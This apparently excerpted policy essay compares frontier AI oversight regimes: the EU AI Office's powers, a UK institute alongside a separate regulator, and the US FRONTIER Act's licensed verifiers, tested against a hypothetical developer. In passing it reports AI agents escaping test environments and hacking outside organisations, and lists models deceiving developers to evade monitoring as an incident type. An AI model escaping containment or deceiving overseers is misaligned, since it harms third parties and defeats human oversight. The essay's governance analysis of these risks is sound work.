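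A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum for a full year would be $365 million, about 3% of an annual turnover of $12 billion. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the energy secretary would have to propose a permanent system of oversight and develop options "including potential nationalization" in case the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely.

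Biometric Update calls this pre-market approval, but it describes a ban on developers that do not comply with the programme and mentions no pass mark. Harrow could apparently hand over everything, receive an alarming risk report and still release the model. If so, the bill would solve the problem of access but leave the power to block a dangerous model to a later law. It would also create a second federal testing team alongside the Commerce Department's centre, spreading scarce experts more thinly unless Congress merged the two.

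### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office is the nearest thing to a working example. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it both evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the rules on their developers. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers in the order in which the Office would normally use them:

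1. Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other information that shows whether it is complying.
2. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
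3. Under Article 93, the Office can require a developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 as adopted in 2024 applies the 3% ceiling to both.

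The Office does not have to go through all four steps. Before it demands access or orders a remedy, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the European Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. The Commission has said it still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues", but may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

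Under the AI Act, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and they must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, but they do not need a licence or other approval before releasing it. The Office therefore shows how one body can test and enforce, but not how a licensing system like ControlAI's would work.

An amending law widened the Office's job just before enforcement began. It was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement, border management and the courts. The Office will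 also receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Its powers over the models themselves stayed much the same, since the list in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) matches the one Christoph drew up before the amendment passed.

The extra work matters because the Office is small. It employed about 125 people in October 2026, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that only 36 of its staff worked in the unit that would use the new powers. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) put the planned expansion at 38 people. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

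These numbers weaken the argument from scarce expertise. A single body keeps its experts together, but legislators can keep adding to its duties. The AI Office has to check copyright policies and the labelling of deepfakes as well as the risk of a model escaping control. It also relies on outsiders for some of its science. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford.

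### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

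By then the Office also had two serious incidents to look into. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

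*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

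The Office has publicly used the first of its four powers, and there is no public sign yet of a compulsory evaluation, an order to withdraw a model or a fine. That is not unusually slow. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining its powers, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. But AI can change a lot in a year. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urge the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

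Another complaint in the letter is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Office will need its own tests to check those declarations. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission said in September that it was building secure test environments for this purpose and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

### Do the powers cover a model still in testing?

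Both summer incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing. The Act exempts some research, and it is a product law that centres on when a company places something on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

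The Commission holds that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could avoid this problem by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

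Harrow would be a harder case than OpenAI. Its model attacked only the company's own test machines, so it has harmed nobody in the EU's internal market. The Office could still ask to see Harrow's risk assessment, under duties that it believes apply throughout a model's life. If Harrow refused on the grounds that the model was still a research project, a court might have to decide, and Harrow could release the model during the case. To avoid this dispute, a legislature should state whether the powers begin at training, at internal use or at release.

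### Would companies stop cooperating?

Critics of a combined body expect developers to become guarded with anyone who can fine them. The European evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before they told the public, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They did so days before the Commission gained the power to fine them. But they already had legal duties under the AI Act, and a break-in at another company is much harder to keep secret than a puzzling result on an internal test machine.

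Soares found that OpenAI also failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for software developers. The Commission could not yet impose fines, but the absence of penalties was not enough to make the company forthcoming, even where it had a legal duty to report.

Since August the AI Office has had to demand documents that the companies did not volunteer. The companies may have become more cautious once fines were possible, or they may never have intended to hand over much. Comparing what OpenAI and Anthropic told the British institute, which cannot fine them, with what they told the AI Office about the same incidents would help show which explanation is right.

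The Commission tries to preserve cooperation by talking to companies informally first. This helps with honest misunderstandings, but a company's lawyers will know that an informal conversation can lead to a formal investigation. The Office can also get information without depending on management, because it can interview staff during an investigation and workers can report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Harrow's engineer could use the tool to report that managers had buried the test result. The tool would be less useful to an engineer who suspected no violation and only wanted help understanding the attack.

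### Could an American agency refuse approval?

An American law that made release depend on government approval would almost certainly be challenged in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely challenges. Mark and Scher work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and think approval rules are sound policy, so other lawyers may rate the legal risks higher than they do.

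Much of the argument would be about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in the 1990s, the developer of an encryption algorithm challenged the requirement to get a government licence before publishing it. A district court accepted that software could be protected speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, and the question remains open.

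Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if a court gave developers more protection, Mark and Scher expect it to treat an approval requirement as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing procedure that can delay speech but has safeguards for the applicant. They think courts would generally allow such a requirement. A law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

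How a developer releases a model could therefore affect its chances in court. If Harrow sells access to a model on its own servers, a ban looks like ordinary regulation of a service. If Harrow wants to publish the model's code and weights for anyone to download, it can argue, much as Bernstein did, that the government is stopping it from publishing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers both kinds of release, so it would be more open to challenge where it applies to published models.

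Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle for approval rules. Under the American courts' major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political importance. A president therefore could not safely turn the Commerce Department's centre into a licensing body by executive order. The short-lived export controls on Anthropic's models in June illustrate the risk of acting on doubtful authority.

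A clear statute would remove that problem, but rulemaking would still be slow. Agencies normally have to follow lengthy procedures before they issue a rule, and AI may have changed by the time they finish. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids some of this delay by putting the compute threshold in the statute. But the energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress approved the change by joint resolution, which is a stricter requirement than H.R. 9363 sets for changing its own definition. A dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold could therefore stay outside the law until Congress acted.

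Mark and Scher consider the risk from due process, the right to fair treatment by the government, negligible. They still advise legislators to define when a developer becomes entitled to develop a model, so that both sides know what the developer loses if it is refused.

### Would developers avoid smaller markets?

A government can require approval only if developers want to sell in its country. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain could make access to models a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people, although it also advised coordinating with the United States and the EU. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere might release its model in Britain late or not at all.

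The EU's difficulty in testing Anthropic's Mythos does not show that regulation drove the company away, though it is the closest thing to evidence for that claim. According to AFP, the EU took months to test the model after the US government imposed export controls. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, Anthropic had turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission responded to Anthropic's reluctance by pointing to the powers it would have in August. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. An EU official has since admitted to AFP that a similar delay could happen again. Powers over a company may be of limited use if the company's own government controls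 who can use the model.

Political pressure may weaken enforcement even if no company leaves. The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and Bloomberg warned that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. A smaller country would have even more reason to hesitate.

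Britain would also get less protection from keeping a model out. If Harrow avoided Britain, a hacker in another country could still use its model to attack a British water-treatment plant, and the British body would have lost its main way to make Harrow submit the model for testing. National approval works better against dangers that reach people through products sold in their own country, such as a medical chatbot that gives harmful advice. To stop attacks from abroad, Britain would need the countries where Harrow does most of its business to impose similar conditions.

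## The case for keeping the institute apart from the regulator

Some people who want binding rules for companies like Harrow would leave testing to the institute and give enforcement to a separate regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, favours this arrangement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already tentatively suggested it.

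### A regulator that relies on the institute

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the regulator could hold developers of the most advanced models to three duties:

- **Safety:** a company must not impose intolerable risks on society when it develops or deploys a model.
- **Cybersecurity:** it must take measures to prevent theft of the model.
- **Transparency:** it must give relevant information to regulators, users and other companies that build on the model.

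These duties state what a company has to achieve and let it choose how, so the regulator could raise its expectations without waiting for a new Act. One option is to cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model of the day, so that the threshold would rise as the largest models used more. Because the safety duty also covers development, it would apply to Harrow before release, but somebody would still have to decide which risks are intolerable.

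Ritchie and colleagues want to protect the British institute's working relationship with developers. They quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was surprised that a government body moved as fast as a startup and ran large-scale tests as soon as it got access to a model. Developers might not welcome a regulator as warmly. Ritchie and colleagues add that the argument for separation would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

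They compare the institute's position to that of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that helps organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks. The NCSC cannot fine anyone. If hackers steal a company's customer records, any fine comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Under a memorandum the two bodies signed in 2023, the NCSC does not pass on what a company has told it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. The regulator can accept this because companies have a separate legal duty to report serious data breaches to it.

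The comparison is imperfect because a hacked company is a victim and wants the NCSC's help, whereas Harrow has built something dangerous and wants to sell it. But the NCSC example still suggests that a regulator needs its own source of information if the institute is to keep what companies tell it confidential.

### Britain's promised AI bill

In 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet fully understand. Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called for binding requirements. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's government had accepted by February 2024 that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules. Labour's manifesto that year promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election in July, the King's Speech, which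 sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. But the government did not fully commit to a bill in that session.

By September 2024 the press was reporting that the technology department planned a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Sixteen companies had made such commitments at a summit in Seoul that year, including a promise to define the risks they would consider intolerable. The bill, as reported, would not create an enforcer.

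The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper, written with academics from Oxford and Cambridge in response to these plans, proposed building up enforcement in stages. Parliament would first give the AI institute a statutory footing without making it a regulator. The institute would monitor developers and publicly report whether they were complying. Existing regulators would handle enforcement, with wider responsibilities if necessary. Until they were ready, ministers could impose penalties based on the institute's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. A new regulator might follow, but setting one up would probably take several years.

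Existing regulators would not help much with Harrow. A water regulator can tell water companies to protect their plants, but it has no authority over the company that made the model. The Tony Blair Institute saw no urgent need for a new regulator because it judged in 2024 that frontier models still posed limited security risks. That judgement is out of date, because in November 2026 the MPs reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

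The paper's warning about delay has held up better. An earlier government intended to make its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation an independent body, but this never happened, and the paper says this made the centre less effective. The AI institute still has no statutory independence either.

The Tony Blair Institute thought early 2025 was the ideal time to introduce a bill. But in January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States.

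Ministers then avoided the subject in Parliament, giving three answers that did not mention a bill. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them. That October a peer asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer. The following March, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the institute's role as improving the science of AI risk and working with companies to manage it.

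Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in the summer of 2026 and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in the cabinet. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told Labour's autumn conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated the law, since copyright holders generally have to sue and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright would also not keep out a model Harrow trained abroad. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the EU restricts models trained abroad in breach of its copyright rules, but Britain does not.

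Narayan sounded more willing to legislate on 12 October, when he promised in a speech at Imperial College London to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the government created an inspectorate of just four people in 1833. His example supports the case for an enforcement body, but the plans he announced did not include one. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

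The government's main legislation in this area is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. In October ministers were considering amendments to cover AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, a water company would have to report an attack by Harrow's model, but Harrow would not have to report that its model was capable of one.

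On 18 November the MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Twelve days later, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham appeared before senior MPs and quoted a letter in which the institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The agreement would aim, among other things, to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. At home he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. The official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions neither a frontier AI bill nor a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, wrote that the prime minister had taken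 up many of the principles in its report, but the voluntary system remains in place.

### Harrow contests a finding

The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Suppose Parliament has adopted their plan and Harrow's model is sixty days from release. The institute's testers get around the model's safeguards in six hours, but the standard requires them to hold for forty. Harrow insists that the model is safe, and the regulator has to decide whether to delay the release.

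Along with a score, the institute has to tell the regulator which version of the model it tested, how many attempts the testers made, what help they had and how confident they are in the result. It also has to send the logs, which contain Harrow's trade secrets. If the institute obtained the logs under a confidentiality agreement, it might be unable to pass them on, and the case would stall before the regulator had started work on it. The Tony Blair Institute therefore wanted the law to let the safety institute share information with regulators for defined purposes.

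Harrow replies that it has since repaired the safeguards, so the institute broke a version that nobody will be able to buy. It also says the testers used a classified hacking method that ordinary criminals do not have. The regulator can deal with the first point by asking the institute to test the repaired version. The second point is harder to settle, because Harrow cannot challenge a method it is not allowed to see. If the regulator asks the institute whether the test was fair, Harrow will object that the institute is judging its own work. The regulator would need an outside reviewer with security clearance, or its own expert.

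The regulator also has to know what the law requires. If ministers have approved the forty-hour standard, six hours clearly fails it. But if the law refers only to "intolerable" risk, Harrow can argue that six hours is enough to deter most attackers, and further testing will not settle that dispute.

Even a fairly smooth case could use up most of the time before release:

| Step | Days taken | Days left before release |
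|---|---:|---:|
| The institute writes up its finding and clears it for sharing | 7 | 53 |
| The regulator studies it and asks questions | 5 | 48 |
| Harrow replies and submits a repaired version | 14 | 34 |
| The institute tests the repaired version | 10 | 24 |
| The regulator decides | 7 | 17 |

If the repaired version also failed, another reply and another test would take 24 days, a week longer than the time left. The regulator would therefore need the power to hold back the model while it decides, and the law would have to say whether the hold continues if Harrow goes to court. The hold would stop Harrow from gaining by delay, but every delay would then cost Harrow money, so the regulator should have a deadline too.

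### Experts and delay

The institute and the regulator would not each need a full laboratory. Narayan says the institute has over a hundred technical experts. The regulator could ask them to build and run the simulated water plant, and employ a smaller group of its own who can read the logs and question both sides. The Tony Blair Institute similarly suggests that existing regulators could share the AI institute's tools, infrastructure and staff.

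But the regulator needs some expertise of its own. If nobody on its staff can tell when a test is flawed, it will approve whatever the institute sends, and the institute will in effect be the only decision-maker. Funding has so far gone mostly to the institute. According to the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper, the British government had allocated £400 million to the safety institute until the end of the decade, and £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI capabilities.

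Setting up the regulator would take much longer than any single case. If Parliament passed a bill at the end of 2027 and the regulator took three years to open, Britain would have no specialist enforcer until the end of 2030, so the temporary arrangements would matter a great deal. Letting ministers impose penalties based on the institute's evidence would be quicker, but it would give the decision on Harrow's model to a politician who might also be trying to persuade Harrow to build a data centre in Britain.

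### Would developers still confide in the institute?

Separation encourages Harrow to be frank only if Harrow believes that some of what it tells the institute will stay confidential. The Tony Blair Institute's plan would make that harder to believe, because the AI institute would name companies that broke the rules and supply the evidence for penalties, while trying to remain the industry's trusted partner. Harrow's lawyers might see little difference between such an institute and an inspectorate.

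A law modelled on the NCSC arrangement could separate the engineer's call for help from the formal test. The institute would keep the call confidential but send the test result to the regulator, and Harrow would have its own duty to report dangerous abilities. The drawback is that the institute might spend a week helping Harrow understand the overnight attack while the regulator knew nothing about it. Parliament could allow the institute to break confidence when danger is imminent, but the wider the exception, the less Harrow would tell it. Parliament could also let the regulator obtain the same facts directly from Harrow, so that it could learn of the danger while the call stayed confidential.

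Britain's recent experience shows that an institute without regulatory powers is not guaranteed access to models. In July 2026 Byrne said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States, and that the institute had resumed testing frontier models by October. The episode weakens the hope that a separate institute would escape American objections to foreign oversight. It is weaker evidence of how developers would behave, since a government imposed the block.

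## The case for private verifiers licensed by government

Harrow could hire a private firm, here called Tallis, to run the forty-hour trial of its safeguards. The government would license Tallis and revoke the licence if its work was poor, so officials would supervise a few verifiers instead of testing every model themselves.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such a system for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government first sets the outcome it wants, as a metric or a principle. In banking, for example, it could set minimum levels of consumer access to credit. The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, that can show their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the industry has to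 buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements and holds its customers to them.

Governments already use performance-based rules, which set a goal and let each company decide how to meet it. Hadfield and Clark want independent specialists to develop the methods and compete on them. Suppose the government required that no model give an amateur a realistic chance of shutting down a water plant. Tallis might test Harrow's model on a simulated plant while a rival verifier examined the model's internals for signs of the skill, and neither would need a legislature to approve its method.

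The government still needs its own experts. *Regulatory Markets* accepts that officials must be able to judge private regulators' results, and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic.

How well verifiers work also depends on how the government rewards them. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market in which AI companies must work with at least one private verifier. If verifiers earn a reward only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely they are being checked, and verifiers have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends rewarding verifiers by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught, which requires the government to discover what they missed.

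### Speed, expertise and pay

Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the verification model in the United States, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a July statement that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom, 2026). If hackers found a quicker way around Harrow's safeguards, Tallis could change its test the following week without waiting for a new law. A government laboratory could do the same.

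A simpler argument is that Tallis would not face the hiring and pay limits in H.R. 9363, the House bill for the Commerce Department's AI centre. It could pay market salaries and pass the cost on to Harrow, so taxpayers would not have to match what AI companies pay.

But higher pay does not immediately create more experts. Tallis might hire its first testers from the government's own centre, leaving officials less able to supervise it. *Both eyes open* does not settle whether developers' staff would quit to start verification companies, or whether AI companies would then buy those companies. The benefit of competing methods is also limited, because if Harrow hires only Tallis, a flaw that only a rival's method could detect will go unnoticed.

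Some tests also need secret information. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. A government could make clearances a condition of a licence, but it might still be reluctant to share its best hacking methods with a company that works for Harrow.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

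The main attempt to put the idea into federal law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers whose models exceed a compute threshold into three tiers. A developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below.

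| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Register; publish and follow a risk framework; commission a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

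A developer has to meet both figures to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a model but not yet sold anything would need neither a risk framework nor an auditor, because it would stay in the bottom tier unless an affiliate's revenue lifted it out. Officials could raise the financial thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

A large developer's framework must explain how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The developer must follow its published framework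 and publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

A large developer registers by filing a yearly statement of its offices, contacts and owners and paying a fee. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement, but officials cannot reject the statement because a model looks dangerous. Registration is therefore much weaker than the training licence that ControlAI proposes for Britain.

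Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Three of the four kinds of incident must be reported even if they cause no harm: someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the developer loses control of the model, or the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

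Harrow's discovery fits none of the four, because its engineers ran the attack on their own test machines and the model stayed under control. Harrow would therefore not have to send the government a 72-hour report. The attack might appear in its summary of risks from internal use, normally due every three months, and in the report it publishes on release day, by which time it would be too late to consult anyone.

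The civil penalty for breaking most of these rules is up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that barely qualified as very large. The penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day. The US attorney general could sue for the penalties, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

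### What a licensed verifier would do

The yearly auditor, who needs no licence, checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, while the verifier decides whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. If Harrow committed in its framework to only a two-hour trial of its safeguards, an auditor could confirm that Harrow had run the trial, and Tallis, the verifier, could still report that the trial was inadequate.

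Tallis would have to report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and Harrow at the same time so that Harrow could not negotiate them in private first. Harrow would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. Tallis would then have seven days to give Harrow a signed opinion on whether that was enough, and Harrow would have to forward the opinion to the government. Harrow would also publish the report with sensitive passages removed.

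New abilities can require a report between these dates. Suppose Tallis learns of the overnight attack when Harrow's model is 60 days from release, and decides that its last favourable report is no longer valid. Tallis has seven days to send a supplemental report, Harrow has seven days to reply, and Tallis has another seven to judge the reply. Harrow must send the government both documents within 21 days of receiving the report, so they could arrive as late as day 28, with 32 days left before release.

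No official has to decide anything at that point. The government can order a further assessment but has no clear power to order a repair. Harrow has to tell the government what action it "intends to take", but that action could be minimal. Harrow would commit a violation if it ignored its own framework, but apparently not if it declined Tallis's advice. The bill requires the licensing rules to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether this refers to developers or verifiers. If Tallis found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order.

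Fathom supports the bill, calling it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, but wants to fill this gap. It asked Congress for a fuller range of tools to act "upstream", so that officials could push a company to fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. By asking for these tools, Fathom, the model's leading advocate, concedes that market discipline alone might not make Harrow carry out the repair.

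### Licensing the verifiers

Before working for Harrow, Tallis would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The government could license Tallis only if it found that the plan was adequate and that Tallis was independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

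The government would have to revoke the licence if Tallis's plan was misleading, its independence was compromised, its methods became obsolete or a model it had verified failed to meet the required standard. Tallis could keep its licence in the last case by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that Harrow had not carried out. This rule is close to what *Both eyes open* recommends, since a verifier keeps its business unless it misses something.

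The standard is vague. A developer has to reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Hadfield and Clark wanted public bodies to set the outcome and private ones to find the methods, but under this standard Tallis would have to decide how many medical discoveries or how much economic growth could justify a small chance of poisoning a city's water. The British MPs would leave such decisions to ministers.

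### What the Commerce Department would do

Most of the government's powers would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The under secretary would license verifiers, receive their reports, set minimum requirements for risk frameworks and order extra assessments. These powers would effectively make the under secretary a regulator, so verification would not replace one.

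The department's existing AI centre has no role in the bill. The June discussion draft put the centre and the rules for frontier developers in the same title, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The two are now in separate bills. If Congress passed both, one part of the department would study models by agreement with developers and another would supervise the companies that verify them.

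The centre's scientists could help the under secretary by repeating a sample of Tallis's tests to see whether Tallis was missing things. But H.R. 9363's ban on regulating with information that developers volunteer might stop the under secretary from using the results against Harrow. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but it sets up no public laboratory to do the work and authorises no budget for the new office.

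### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this preemption. The word "new" could still be disputed in court, since a state might argue that a law already in force is not new.

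California and New York require the largest developers to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report incidents. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, which will begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

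The June draft went further, with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Its narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft, according to a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

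Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the industry group CCIA, said that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable concern about AI laws in general but has little bearing on this bill, whose rules apply only to companies that can afford to train frontier models. CCIA has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

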